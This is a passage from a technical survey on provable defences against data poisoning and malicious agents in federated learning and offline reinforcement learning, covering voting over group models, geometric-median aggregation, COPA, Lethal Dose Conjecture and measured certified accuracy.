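$$\underline{p} = \left(\frac{0.001}{2575}\right)^{1/15} \approx 0.37.$$

This is below one half, so the method abstains even when the vote is unanimous, which is the best possible result. It therefore abstains on every input, and its certified accuracy is zero even without an attack. By the same arithmetic, at least 22 groups must agree for the method to give any answer, and at least 26 groups of two must agree for it to certify an answer against one malicious agent. By contrast, 15 separate pairs that agree can tolerate seven malicious agents.

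When there are few agents, training a model for every possible group instead of a sample solves the problem. With all 435 pairs trained, the vote shares are exact, so there is no $\alpha$ and no need to abstain. But each person's phone then has to help train 29 models.

### What the tightness theorem rules out

Cao and colleagues also prove that their level is tight, meaning that nobody can prove a higher one without assumptions about how the groups train. For any set of more than $m^*$ malicious agents, they construct a training algorithm that is consistent with the known bounds on the vote shares but lets another answer win or tie. In the main case, the algorithm outputs $y$ for every group that contains one of these agents while they are honest, and $z$ once they are malicious. This algorithm is a lookup table that no one would use for training, so the theorem doesn't show that averaging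 or the median would fail with $m^*+1$ malicious agents.

The level is tight only if the bounds are rounded to possible vote shares, which are multiples of $1/\binom{n}{k}$. With 15 pairs, a lower bound of 0.81 means the winner has at least 13 of the 15 votes and the runner-up has at most two. The gap is then at least 11/15, or 0.73, which is enough to certify against one malicious agent, whereas the unrounded gap of 0.62 is not. With 1,000 agents, the rounding makes almost no difference.

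The theorem also assumes that only bounds on the shares of $y$ and $z$ are known. A server that has trained the models has more information, including which groups voted for which answer, which agents belong to each group, and the scores that each model gives to the other answers. Three methods for poisoned samples use such information to prove higher levels.

### Finite Aggregation: counting what each agent can change

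In Finite Aggregation, Wang, Levine and Feizi split the training samples into $Nd$ parts instead of $N$, and use each part to train $d$ of $Nd$ models. Each model still learns from about $1/N$ of the data, and each sample still reaches $1/N$ of the models. The $d$ models that a poisoned sample reaches may not all have voted for the winner, so the sample often does less damage than the worst case assumes.

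Suppose 16 agents form eight separate pairs, and the vote is four for "cat" and one each for "dog", "bird", "fox" and "cow". The gap is 3, so the level is 1. Now suppose the agents stand in a ring and each one pairs with both neighbours. This gives 16 overlapping pairs, with each agent in two of them. Suppose also that the vote keeps the same proportions, with eight for "cat" and two for each of the others, and that the votes for "cat" alternate with the rest around the ring. The gap is now 6.

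Each agent belongs to one pair that voted "cat" and one that didn't. An attacker who wants "dog" to win can shrink the gap by 2 with the first pair and by at most 1 with the second. Two malicious agents can therefore shrink it by at most 6, which would produce a tie. "Cat" wins the tie if it has the lowest index, so the level is 2 instead of 1. If the votes for "cat" were all next to each other, some agents could shrink the gap by 4, and the level would be 1 again.

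In general, let $f_g$ be the answer of group $g$. The most that agent $i$ can take from the gap between $y$ and a rival $z$ is

$$L_i = \sum_{g \ni i}\big(1 + [f_g = y] - [f_g = z]\big),$$

where the sum runs over the groups that contain the agent. The answer $y$ withstands $m$ malicious agents if, for every rival $z$, the $m$ largest values of $L_i$ add up to no more than $v_y - v_z - [z<y]$. With separate groups each sum has a single term of at most 2, which leads back to the earlier formula.

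Wang, Levine and Feizi prove this for samples, but the proof also applies to agents. It allows a poisoned sample to change the models it reaches in any way, and a malicious agent can do no worse to its own groups. The server could hash user IDs into $Nd$ small cells and assign each cell to $d$ groups. The result is deterministic, so the server never has to abstain or keep the groups secret.

The obstacle is the extra training. On CIFAR-10, with $N=50$ and $d=32$, the share of test images that provably withstood ten inserted or deleted samples rose from 46.4% to 50.3%, but this required training 1,600 models instead of 50. Accuracy on clean data hardly changed. A data centre can do the extra training by spending more money. With federated training, each phone would have to help train 32 models, and 500 groups would become 16,000.

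### Run-Off Election: using the votes for other answers

A group model usually computes a score for every possible answer and votes for the one with the highest score. *Run-Off Election* uses these scores to add a second round of voting. The first round is an ordinary vote that selects the top two answers. In the second, each model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

Suppose seven group models vote three for "cat", two for "dog", one for "fox" and one for "bird". Under plurality voting, one captured group can switch its vote from "cat" to "dog", and "dog" then wins three to two, so the level is 0. Suppose also that the "fox" and "bird" models both score "cat" above "dog". In a run-off between those two, "cat" wins five to two, and one captured group can only narrow that to four to three.

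The attacker could also try to push "cat" out of the top two in the first round. Moving one vote from "cat" to "fox" creates a three-way tie at two votes each. "Cat" still reaches the run-off if it has the lowest index, but if it has the highest, it is out and the certified level is 0. The attacker could also take votes from "dog" so that "cat" faces a different opponent in the run-off. In this example, that fails if every model that did not vote for "fox" or "bird" scores "cat" above both. If "cat" has the lowest index, the certified level is 1, because two captured groups can turn the run-off into a four-to-three win for "dog".

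The certificate must therefore cover both rounds, and its value is the smaller of the two results. For the first round, *Run-Off Election* uses dynamic programming to find the fewest changes that could let two other answers both overtake the winner. Adding the run-off to Finite Aggregation raised certified accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on MNIST and 4.7 on CIFAR-10. With separate parts, the run-off sometimes beat Finite Aggregation while needing about 32 times less training. It can slightly reduce accuracy on clean data.

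This method suits agents better than Finite Aggregation does because it needs no extra training. The server already has the group models and can read their scores, and the proof holds whatever scores a captured model gives. The method improves on a single vote only when some groups vote for answers outside the top two, so it doesn't help when there are only two possible answers or when the vote is unanimous. The number of captured groups it can tolerate is still capped at half.

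### EnsembleCert: how hard each model is to change

The usual certificate assumes that one bad sample is enough to control a model, which is often far too pessimistic. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, replace this assumption with a calculation for attackers who can only change labels. Their method, EnsembleCert, first finds how many labels an attacker must flip to make each model give each possible answer. It then looks for the smallest set of flips that changes the result of the vote.

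For example, suppose five models vote four to one for "cat" over "dog". The usual certificate tolerates one flipped label, because two could turn the vote into three to two for "dog". But suppose the four "cat" models would need 3, 5, 8 and 9 flipped labels to change their votes. The attacker must change two of these votes, which takes at least 3 + 5 = 8 flips, so the vote tolerates 7.

With many models and answers, there are too many combinations to try. Mohgaonkar and colleagues show that it is enough to find, for each rival answer, the smallest attack that puts it ahead of the current winner, ignoring the other answers. If that attack makes a third answer win instead, then the smallest attack that puts the third answer ahead is no larger. This turns the search into a version of the knapsack problem, which a computer can solve in time that grows with the square of the number of models.

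The first step is harder because it requires an exact account of how a model depends on its labels. They obtain one for infinitely wide neural networks, a theoretical limit in which training becomes equivalent to a simpler method that compares a new input with the training samples. In one version with two classes, the prediction is a weighted count of the training labels, with more weight for samples that resemble the input, so the best attack flips the most influential labels first. For networks of ordinary width, the result is an approximation that improves with width. They also tested ordinary networks, using a looser existing method for the first step.

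Dividing the data into more parts sometimes made the vote less secure. On CIFAR-10, the vote withstood a median of 219 flipped labels with ten parts and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, the medians were 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. These models were already robust because of strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model from fitting individual samples too closely. With weak regularisation, more parts helped. In several comparisons, a single model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than any vote.

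This does not mean that a single federated model is safer than a vote among groups, because a malicious agent can do more than flip a few labels. With plain averaging, one such agent can change its group's vote, as the usual proof assumes. The calculation also requires training data that the server doesn't have.

The second step would still work for agents if someone could prove how many malicious members each group withstands. Suppose 100 separate groups of ten agree on the answer with the lowest index. The usual level is 50. If each group provably withstood one malicious member, the attacker would need two agents in each of 51 groups, or 102 agents, and the level would rise to 101. But the known guarantees for base aggregation rules apply to parameters, not answers.

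### The Lethal Dose Conjecture: a proposed limit

The limit that Wang, Levine and Feizi propose in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) would apply to all such improvements. They conjecture that, for a training set of $S$ samples, an attacker who inserts or removes on the order of $S/s$ samples on average can make any learner do no better than a random guess. Here $s$ is the smallest number of clean samples from which some learner finds the most likely label for a given input with a fixed probability, such as 90%.

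They prove it for some extreme cases. In one, every input has its own unrelated label, so a learner can only memorise. With 1,000 equally common inputs, it needs on the order of 1,000 samples to have a good chance of seeing the input whose label it must predict. An attacker needs to corrupt only the copies of that input, which are a thousandth of the data. In another case, a learner already knows which samples belong together and only has to learn each cluster's name. The number of samples it needs grows with the number of classes, and the share of the data an attacker must corrupt shrinks at the same rate.

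A more general argument uses two possible worlds with different right answers. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between their data, which is the largest difference between any event's probabilities in the two worlds. A learner needs at least on the order of $1/\delta$ samples to tell the worlds apart, but an attacker can make one look exactly like the other by changing, on average, a share $\delta$ of the samples.

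A vote among separate parts comes close to this limit. If each part holds the $s$ samples that a good learner needs, there are $S/s$ models, and the correct ones form a majority by a fixed margin. To change the outcome, the attacker must change a fixed fraction of the models, which takes on the order of $S/s$ samples. If the conjecture is true, better ways of counting votes can improve the result only by a constant factor. EnsembleCert's high numbers don't contradict this, because its attacker can only flip labels, while the conjecture is about attackers who can add and remove samples.

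Learners that need less data could bring larger gains. Wang, Levine and Feizi tested this by giving the models more varied versions of their training images, such as shifted or recoloured copies. On CIFAR-10, the models reached the same accuracy with half the data, so the training set could be split into twice as many parts and the vote tolerated roughly twice as many poisoned samples. On a set of traffic signs, the number tolerated more than tripled. They also found that using a nearest-neighbour learner for the voting models made voting about as robust as a similar nearest-neighbour defence that had seemed much more robust.

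The conjecture has a weak point when labels are noisy. Suppose 55% of people call a blurred photograph a cat and 45% a dog. It takes about 270 labels to identify the more common answer with 95% confidence, so the conjecture suggests a limit of about one poisoned label in 270. Yet with a million labels, a plain count stays correct until the attacker flips almost 5% of them, or one in 20. The difference grows as the labels get noisier, so no constant factor can account for it. This is consistent with the general argument, which shows only that a learner needs at least $1/\delta$ samples.

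The conjecture concerns samples, but the argument about two worlds works for draws of any kind, so one can treat an agent's whole data set as a single draw. A learner then needs data from at least about $1/\delta$ agents, and an attacker who replaces the data of a share $\delta$ of the agents can prevent the learner from telling which world is real. This extension is not in the paper, and it assumes that the agents' data sets are independent draws from the same distribution. It suggests that group size matters more than how the groups overlap. Reducing separate groups from four agents to two raises the ceiling from 12.5% to 25% of the agents, while using all possible pairs instead of separate pairs raises it only from 25% to about 29%.

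## Proofs for agents that act: voting on discrete actions and the median of continuous ones

A classifier answers each question separately, but an agent that acts makes a long series of choices, and each action changes the state in which it chooses the next. The action may also be a number, such as how hard to push, and policies rarely propose exactly the same number. Fang and colleagues adapted the scheme with separate groups to both situations.

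As in FLCert-D, a hash assigns the agents to $N$ groups, each of which trains one policy. After training, an agent runs all $N$ policies on the current state $s$ at each step, merges the $N$ proposed actions into one and carries it out.

### Voting on discrete actions

If the actions come from a short list, the policies hold a plurality vote. The first theorem of Fang and colleagues is the formula for labels with actions in their place. If $v_j(s)$ policies propose action $j$ in state $s$, with $y$ and $z$ the winner and runner-up as before, the certified security level is

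$$m^*(s) = \left\lfloor \frac{v_y(s) - v_z(s) - [z<y]}{2} \right\rfloor .$$

The tolerance level now varies from state to state. In the Cart Pole test, with five policies and two actions, a 5–0 vote tolerates two malicious agents, a 4–1 vote tolerates one, and a 3–2 vote tolerates none. The policies may all agree when the pole leans clearly to one side, but split 3–2 when it is almost upright and a push in either direction would work.

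A trained policy assigns a probability to each action, and agents often sample their action from these probabilities. The theorem assumes that each policy's proposal is fixed. With random sampling, two clean runs could produce different votes in the same state, so each policy has to propose its most probable action or sample with a fixed seed.

### The geometric median

Suppose five policies propose to push with forces of 0.10, 0.12, 0.13, 0.15 and 0.40. A vote is useless here because every proposal gets one vote, and a single captured group could set the average to any value. Fang and colleagues use the geometric median, the action with the smallest total distance to all the proposals:

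$$\Phi(s) = \arg\min_{a} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \lVert F_j(s) - a \rVert ,$$

where $F_j(s)$ is the proposal of group $j$ and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the ordinary straight-line distance. If the action is a single number, this is the usual median, the middle value.

Each proposal in effect pulls the answer towards itself. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances, so a proposal a thousand times as far away pulls a thousand times as hard. With the geometric median, every proposal pulls equally hard, however far away it is, so a minority cannot outweigh a majority that pulls the other way.

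In the table, an attacker captures the groups with the lowest proposals, one after another, and makes each of them propose 10.

| Captured groups | Proposals | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10, 0.12, 0.13, 0.15, 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.12, 0.13, 0.15, 0.40, 10 | 0.15 | 2.16 |
| 2 | 0.13, 0.15, 0.40, 10, 10 | 0.40 | 4.14 |
| 3 | 0.15, 0.40, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 6.11 |

With one or two captured groups, the median stays within the range of the clean proposals, and it would not change if the attacker proposed 1,000 instead of 10. With three, the attacker has a majority and sets the action. Even two captured groups triple the force, though, because they make the largest clean proposal the median.

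An even number of groups creates something like a tie. When the proposals lie on a line, every point between the two middle proposals has the same total distance to the proposals, so the software needs a fixed rule, such as taking the lower of the two. Fang and colleagues used odd numbers of groups in their tests.

For actions with several components, one could instead take the median of each component separately. Suppose three policies each propose to fire a different one of three thrusters at full power. The median for each thruster is zero, so none fires, although every policy proposed the same total thrust. With the geometric median, each thruster fires at a third of its full power, which preserves the total.

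Fang and colleagues also tried merging the actions with a plain average or a trimmed mean, and found both vulnerable. They say the trimmed mean failed because it treats each coordinate separately and so cannot discard a whole proposal. But they ran this test on Inverted Pendulum, where the action is a single force, with only one coordinate. The attacker may instead have controlled more groups than the rule trimmed.

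### How far the merged action can move

The second theorem covers continuous actions. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the merged action without an attack and $\Phi'(s)$ the merged action with $m$ malicious agents. If $m < N/2$, then

$$\lVert \Phi(s) - \Phi'(s) \rVert \;\le\; \frac{2w(N-m)}{N-2m},$$

where $w$ is the largest distance between any clean proposal and the clean merged action. The action can change, but only by a limited amount.

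Fang and colleagues take the main step from an existing lemma and leave out its proof, which is short. Let $D$ be the distance between the old and the new merged action. At least $N-m$ proposals are unchanged. Each lies within $w$ of the old action, so it is at least $D-w$ from the new one, and its distance grows by at least $D-2w$. The distance to a captured group's proposal can shrink by at most $D$. Since the new action minimises the total distance, the total cannot be larger there than at the old action:

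$$(N-m)(D-2w) - mD \le 0.$$

Solving for $D$ gives the theorem.

In the example with five forces, the outlier at 0.40 makes $w = 0.27$. The theorem limits the change in the median to 0.72 with one malicious agent and 1.62 with two, but the median moved by only 0.02 and 0.27. When each proposal is a single number, $m$ captured groups can shift the median by at most $m$ places in the sorted list of clean proposals. This much tighter bound gives worst cases of exactly 0.02 and 0.27.

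The theorem is also loose for actions with several components. If $D > w$, the unchanged proposals all lie in a ball of radius $w$ around the old action, so each pulls the new action back towards the old one with a strength of at least $\sqrt{1-w^2/D^2}$. The captured groups can offset a total pull of at most $m$. Therefore $(N-m)\sqrt{1-w^2/D^2} \le m$, which gives

$$D \le \frac{w(N-m)}{\sqrt{N(N-2m)}} .$$

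With five groups, the change is then at most $1.03w$ for one malicious agent and $1.34w$ for two, compared with $2.67w$ and $6w$ in the theorem. This sharper bound follows from the geometry and is not in the paper by Fang and colleagues.

Such a bound is useful only when $w$ is small. Suppose three policies steer left around an obstacle (−1) and two steer right (+1). One captured group can move the median from −1 to +1. Here $w=2$, and the theorem allows a change of 5.3, which is more than the whole steering range. As with a 3–2 vote, the theorem guarantees nothing useful when the policies disagree.

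An agent also can't calculate $w$ during an attack, because $w$ depends on the clean proposals and a captured group can propose something enormous. When each proposal is a single number, the agent can instead sort the proposals it sees. If at most one of five groups is captured, the clean median lies between the second and fourth proposals in the sorted list.

When actions have several components, there is no exact formula for the geometric median, so software must approximate it. The lemma allows a small relative error in the total distance to the proposed actions, but an attacker can increase both the total and the error by proposing a very distant action. Clipping every proposal to the permitted range before merging limits this effect.

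The default test, with more malicious agents than groups, lies outside this theorem too.

### From one state to a whole episode

Both theorems apply to a single state. For discrete actions, they extend to a whole episode, from the starting state to the end, if every state along the way has a level of at least $m$. The attacked policies then choose the same first action as the clean ones. If the environment's randomness is also the same, they reach the same second state, choose the same action there, and so on to the end, so the path and the total reward are unchanged.

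The level of an episode is therefore the lowest level of any state in it. A Cart Pole episode lasts up to 500 steps. If the five policies split 3–2 in 1% of states, and these states occurred independently, only 0.7% of full-length episodes would contain no such split. Neighbouring states resemble each other, so the true share would differ, but the policies must still agree in almost every state for a long episode to have a high level.

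The acting agent can check this as it goes, because the formula also works with the votes cast during an attack. As long as the level has never fallen below $m$, the agent knows it is still on the clean path. It could stop or hand over control at the first state where the level falls below $m$.

Many environments are random, but the argument still gives a bound on the average reward. Suppose 80% of clean episodes pass only through states with a level of at least $m$, and each of these episodes has the maximum total reward of 500. Under attack, the same random events produce these same episodes, so the average reward is at least 400 if no other episode has a negative total. Lunar Lander also gives negative rewards, so a bound there would require a lower limit on an episode's total reward.

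A low level in one state does not mean that the attack will do much damage. After one wrong push in Cart Pole, the next few pushes may rebalance the pole. But the attacked policies are then in states that the clean run never visited, and the levels along the clean run give no information about those states.

With continuous actions, the path can change even if the bound holds in every state. Suppose the numbers in the example are accelerations of a hovering drone in metres per second squared. One captured group shifts the median by 0.02, and a constant error of that size moves the drone 36 metres in a minute if nothing corrects it.

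Usually something does correct it, because the policies see the drone drifting and respond. Whether the error grows depends on how the environment and the policies react to it. Suppose the merged action changes by at most $B$ in every state that the attacked policies visit, and each unit of change in the action shifts the next state by at most $g$. Suppose also that one step under the clean policies multiplies any existing difference between two states by at most $q$. After $h$ steps, the attacked and clean paths differ by at most

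$$gB\,(1 + q + q^2 + \dots + q^{h-1}).$$

If $q=0.9$, the difference never exceeds $10gB$. After 100 steps, it can reach $100gB$ if $q=1$ and about $2{,}610gB$ if $q=1.05$. This is a standard stability calculation, and Fang and colleagues give no such bound for an episode.

### COPA: a guarantee for the total reward

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) had already shown how to bound the reward of an episode even when some actions change. It studies offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded trajectories without trying out actions during training. The attacker can add and remove whole trajectories. COPA applies Deep Partition Aggregation, splitting the recordings into $N$ parts and training one policy on each. For a single state, it gives the same formula as the first theorem above, with changed trajectories in place of malicious agents.

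To bound the reward, one has to know which actions an attacker can force. With $m$ captured policies, the attacker can give action $j$ up to $m$ extra votes, all taken from its rivals. Wu and colleagues prove that $j$ can win exactly when

$$\sum_{i \neq j} \max\{v_i - v_j - m + [i<j],\, 0\} \le m.$$

The left side is the total number of votes that the rivals must lose for $j$ to win. If the vote is 9–5–1 and the order runs from the most popular action to the least, three captured policies can force the second action, but forcing the third takes five.

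COPA then builds a tree of possible episodes. It starts at the initial state, follows every action that the attacker could force there, and does the same in each state it reaches. The lowest total reward on any branch is the guaranteed minimum for that $m$. To find the minimum for a larger $m$, it adds the branches that become possible.

Suppose a game has a clean reward of 20, and the vote is 3–2 in one state and unanimous in all the others. The state-by-state guarantee fails if one trajectory is changed, and it gives no information about the reward. COPA follows both actions from the state with the 3–2 vote. If the wrong action lowers the reward by one point and the later votes are again unanimous, the guaranteed reward is 19. If it ends the game halfway through, with 10 points, the guaranteed reward is 10.

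The true minimum may be higher because, as with certified accuracy, the search assumes the worst set of captured policies separately for each state.

The search requires a fixed starting state and an environment without randomness, and the tree can grow exponentially with episode length. Wu and colleagues therefore stopped after 400 steps in Freeway, a video game about crossing a busy road, and after 75 in Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball against bricks. With 50 policies and a plain vote, the clean rewards in these short runs were only 4 and 2 points. In Highway, a driving simulation, they could search complete 30-step episodes. For random environments, they suggest sampling the possible next states to get a bound that holds with high probability. Continuous actions would give each state infinitely many branches.

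The search needs only the votes and the number of policies that may be captured, so it would also work for policies trained by groups of agents. In Cart Pole with one malicious agent, for instance, the tree would branch only at states with a 3–2 vote. Fang and colleagues did not try this.

### Votes from several moments

Wu and colleagues use the term "bottleneck states" for states where the policies disagree and a wrong action could have serious consequences. In Breakout, for example, a wrong move just before the ball reaches the paddle can lose the ball. To protect such states, they tried adding up the votes from several recent states.

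In their example, six policies choose between two actions. They split 3–3 in the current state, so one captured policy can change the outcome, but over the last seven states the votes are 36 to 6. A captured policy that always supported the winner can shrink this gap of 30 by 14 by switching its seven votes to the other action. Two captured policies can shrink it by at most 28, so the level rises from 0 to 2. Wu and colleagues also let the software choose the number of states that gives the clearest result, but the level is then only 1 because the attacker can influence that choice too.

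Adding up votes across states helps only if the right action tends to stay the same. In Freeway, the player mostly walks forward, and adding up votes usually raised the certified levels. In Highway, the plain vote changed its action in more than half of the steps. With 50 policies trained by DQN, a common learning method, adding up the votes of four states reduced the clean reward from the plain vote's 29.1 to 13.4. A single policy trained on all the data scored 28.9, so the plain vote did not lower the reward.

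The average level also varied widely between games. With 50 policies trained by DQN and a plain vote, no state can have a level above 25, and the average was 16.8 in Freeway, 7.2 in Highway and 2.1 in Breakout.

### Guarantees for continuous actions and random environments

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed COPA's restrictions by a different method. They add random noise during training so that a few trajectories can have only a limited influence on the resulting policy. This technique, differential privacy, was invented to protect personal data. If $J$ is the expected reward after clean training and $b$ the highest possible reward, with no rewards below zero, the expected reward after poisoning is at least

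$$e^{-\varepsilon}(J - b\delta).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ measure how much the poisoned trajectories can change the probabilities of different training outcomes. For example, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and a negligible $\delta$, at least 61% of the expected reward remains. The proof uses only the total reward, so it also holds for continuous actions and random environments, and it already accounts for small errors that build up during an episode.

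The noise reduces clean performance. In Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot with continuous actions, the average reward fell from 96.5 without noise to between 90.5 and 83.4, depending on how much noise was added. The guarantee also applies to an average over the randomness of training, so an individual policy may do worse.

Liu and colleagues report that in Freeway their method guarantees at least half the reward with 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. Much of this difference comes from the size of the data sets. Their Freeway data set has 976 trajectories, so 7.17% is 70 trajectories. COPA's 0.008% would be less than one trajectory in that set, so it presumably refers to about ten of the 121,892 trajectories that Wu and colleagues used.

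Liu and colleagues ran both methods on the same data with DQN, at similar clean rewards. In Freeway, an average of 58.7 poisoned trajectories could not change an action under their method, compared with 10.1 under COPA. In Breakout, the averages were 7.6 and 6.6. Both methods protect only against changed recordings, not falsified updates.

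## Measured guarantees: what is lost in clean performance and what is gained in robustness

The proofs derive a certified security level from the vote gap, so the strength of the guarantee depends on how often the group models agree. Researchers can measure this without running an attack. They train all the groups with honest agents, have every group model label each input in a test set, and count the votes. They then use the theorem to find each input's certified level, and calculate certified accuracy from those levels and the correct labels.

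One training run is enough for every value of $m$. A larger $m$ requires a larger vote gap, so certified accuracy can only fall as $m$ grows.

The resulting lower bound on accuracy does not measure how likely an attacker is to control $m$ agents. It applies to the test set, and *CARVY-FL* notes that it extends to later use only if new inputs come from the same distribution. The individual certificates hold even if the distribution changes.

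### The experiments of 2021 and 2022

In 2021, Cao and colleagues spread the 60,000 training images of MNIST over 1,000 agents and drew 500 overlapping groups of ten. With 20 malicious agents, certified accuracy was 88%. The test is demanding because about 18% of all possible groups of ten contain at least one malicious agent and, after allowing for sampling, about 79% of the 500 models must label an image correctly for it to count as certified.

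The 2022 experiments by Cao and colleagues covered five data sets. Two are versions of MNIST, one with the digits spread evenly over the agents and one where each agent has mostly one digit. The others are small photographs from CIFAR-10, activity data from 30 people's phones, and posts by 80,000 Reddit users, from which a model learns to predict the next word. The last two columns of the table come from simple arithmetic.

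| Data set | Agents | Groups | Training data per group | Highest possible level, separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, even | 1,000 | 500 | 120 images | 250 (25% of agents) |
| MNIST, skewed | 1,000 | 500 | 120 images | 250 (25%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 20 | 2,500 images | 10 (10%) |
| Phone activity | 30 | 15 | 515 examples | 7 (23%) |
| Reddit | 80,000 | 500 | 39,500 posts | 250 (0.3%) |

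On the even version of MNIST, separate groups reached a certified accuracy of 81% with 100 malicious agents. The 2021 design would have scored zero because it could not guarantee any prediction against more than 60. Most of the improvement comes from reducing the group size from ten agents to two. On Reddit, with 160 users in each group, even a unanimous vote gives no protection against an attacker who controls one in every 300 accounts.

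In both years, a single model trained with FedAvg was more accurate than the vote when every agent was honest, but its certified accuracy was zero with even one malicious agent. The 2022 comparison also included CRFL, a defence whose proof covers one particular kind of backdoor attack. CRFL was also more accurate than the vote without an attacker, but it had no guarantee against even one malicious agent that was not limited to that kind of attack.

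The certified figures also put an upper bound on how much accuracy was lost by voting. Certified accuracy never rises with $m$, so the 2021 vote must have labelled at least 88% of the images correctly without an attack, and the 2022 vote on even data at least 81%. Even compared with a perfect single model, the votes therefore lost at most 12 and 19 percentage points respectively, and probably less. No such bound is available for harder tasks, where a model trained on a twentieth of the data may be much worse than one trained on all of it.

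Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement on test inputs that carried a backdoor trigger, such as a pattern of pixels. Certified accuracy was similar to that on normal inputs, because triggers are small and usually don't affect a cleanly trained model's predictions.

### Why more groups help, and when they stop helping

Suppose a share $s$ of the $N$ group models label an image correctly and all the others agree on the same wrong label. The vote gap is then $N(2s-1)$, and the level is about

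$$N\left(s-\tfrac12\right).$$

Adding groups raises $N$, but each model then learns from fewer agents, so $s$ usually falls. Going from 100 groups with $s=0.95$ to 500 groups with $s=0.80$ would raise the level from about 45 to about 150. Going to 1,000 groups with $s=0.60$ would lower it to about 100. Extra groups also reduce clean accuracy, because $s$ may fall below one half for difficult images, and the vote then gets them wrong even without an attacker.

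The 2022 experiments showed this trade-off as $N$ varied. With more groups, accuracy without an attack was lower, but the vote tolerated more malicious agents. The trade-off also appeared in the 2021 results, where larger groups gave better clean accuracy but certified accuracy fell to zero sooner.

*CARVY-FL* tests its own way of forming groups and also measures the trade-off for FLCert-D with between 1 and 100 groups. The tests of FLCert-D used 100 agents with 500 images each and a small neural network. The score is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against $m$, averaged over six runs. The maximum in the table is the score that perfect, unanimous models would get, which follows from the tie rule and the limit of half the groups.

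| Groups | Agents per group, on average | Score on MNIST | Maximum score | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 47 | 50 | 95% |
| 5 | 20 | 221 | 250 | 88% |
| 10 | 10 | 335 | 460 | 73% |
| 14 | 7 | 403 | 660 | 61% |
| 20 | 5 | 413 | 960 | 43% |
| 33 | 3 | 356 | 1,650 | 22% |
| 50 | 2 | 245 | 2,460 | 10% |
| 100 | 1 | 19 | 4,960 | 0.4% |

A single group scores 47, the area of the triangle under a curve that falls from about 95% at $m=0$ to zero at $m=1$. As the number of groups grows, the maximum possible score rises, but the models achieve a smaller and smaller share of it. The score is highest at 20 groups on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, but the peak is rather flat. On MNIST, 12 groups scored 390, 18 scored 374 and 22 scored 406. On Fashion-MNIST, 14 and 20 groups were practically equal, at 300.3 and 300.9. With six runs each, these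 results suggest that roughly 12 to 22 groups work well, but they don't establish an exact optimum.

The decline beyond 20 groups is steep because each agent in this experiment had images of only two of the ten digits. With 100 groups, each model has seen only two digits and can't recognise the other eight. In the 2022 experiments, most agents had at least a few examples of every digit, and groups of two still worked well. The best number of groups therefore has to be found for each task and population of agents.

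### Separate groups compared with random ones

For a fair comparison, Cao and colleagues gave the random groups the same average size as the separate ones, so that each agent helped to train one model on average under either method. On both versions of MNIST and on Reddit, each with 500 groups, separate groups had higher certified accuracy when few agents were malicious, but random groups did better when many were.

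This agrees with the formulas, in which random groups do better only when the vote is close to unanimous. For pairs drawn from 1,000 agents and a test set of 10,000 images, the two methods are equal when about 98% of the models agree, and both then tolerate about 240 malicious agents. If both methods produce equally good models, random groups are better only when nearly a quarter of all agents are malicious, which is extreme for most applications.

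With random groups, the method could not guarantee robustness against even one malicious agent on CIFAR-10 or the phone data. Both experiments used too few groups, so the method always abstained. Even if all 20 CIFAR-10 models agree on a label, the lower bound on that label's true share of the vote is only about 0.45.

The 2021 experiments tested how many random groups are enough. Certified accuracy on MNIST rose considerably from 100 groups to 500, but hardly at all from 500 to 1,000. This is because the highest possible level for groups of ten, by the formula, is 42 with 100 groups, 60 with 500 and 63 with 1,000. Allowing a larger error probability $\alpha$ also raised certified accuracy, though by the same formula a tenfold increase raises the highest level only from 60 to 61.

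### Aggregation rules, random seeds and uneven data

Cao and colleagues compared five base aggregation rules on the skewed version of MNIST. They used 200 groups because the robust rules need more than two agents per group. Averaging, the median and the trimmed mean gave similar certified accuracy. Krum did worse because it keeps one agent's update and discards the rest, so its models learn from less data.

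Certified accuracy rewards a rule only for producing accurate models from honest agents, so the median gets no credit here for resisting bad updates.

The fifth rule, FLTrust, had the highest certified accuracy when few agents were malicious. With this rule, the server computes an update from its own small, clean data set, here 100 examples, and weights the agents' updates by how closely they match its own. The extra data help small groups learn better models, and the groups stay separate as long as no agent can influence these data. However, many servers in federated learning have no such data.

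Random seeds mattered little in the test with 50 pairs of seeds, which used 500 groups and the skewed version of MNIST. This may not hold with fewer groups or more extreme differences between agents. *CARVY-FL* reports a standard deviation of around 10 percentage points between runs for certified accuracy at $m=4$, using 20 groups and agents that each had 50 images of two digits. An operator who trains the system once could therefore get a certified accuracy well above or below the average.

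Uneven data lower the guarantee even when the skew is moderate. Cao and colleagues divided the agents into ten sets, one for each digit. They gave each image to its digit's own set with probability $q$ and split the remaining images equally among the other nine sets. The data are even when $q=0.1$. When $q=0.5$, about 30 of an agent's 60 images show the same digit, and only three or four show each of the others, so a pair of agents may have only seven images of a 4 to learn from. With 500 separate groups and 100 malicious agents, the best certified accuracy was 74% at $q=0.5$, compared with 81% on the even data.

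Larger groups compensate for some of this. In the 2021 experiments with groups of ten, Cao and colleagues raised $q$ to 0.9, so that an average agent had 54 images of one digit and less than one of each other digit. Certified accuracy with ten malicious agents was still 83%.

### What training costs

Training 500 models sounds 500 times as expensive as training one, but for the agents it need not cost more at all. Suppose that a single model needs $T$ rounds and that the server selects a share $\beta$ of the agents in each round. An average agent then takes part in $\beta T$ rounds. If a group model needs $T_g$ rounds with a share $\beta_g$ of the group's agents, the numbers are

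$$\beta_g T_g \ \text{ for separate groups,} \qquad \frac{kN}{n}\,\beta_g T_g \ \text{ for random groups.}$$

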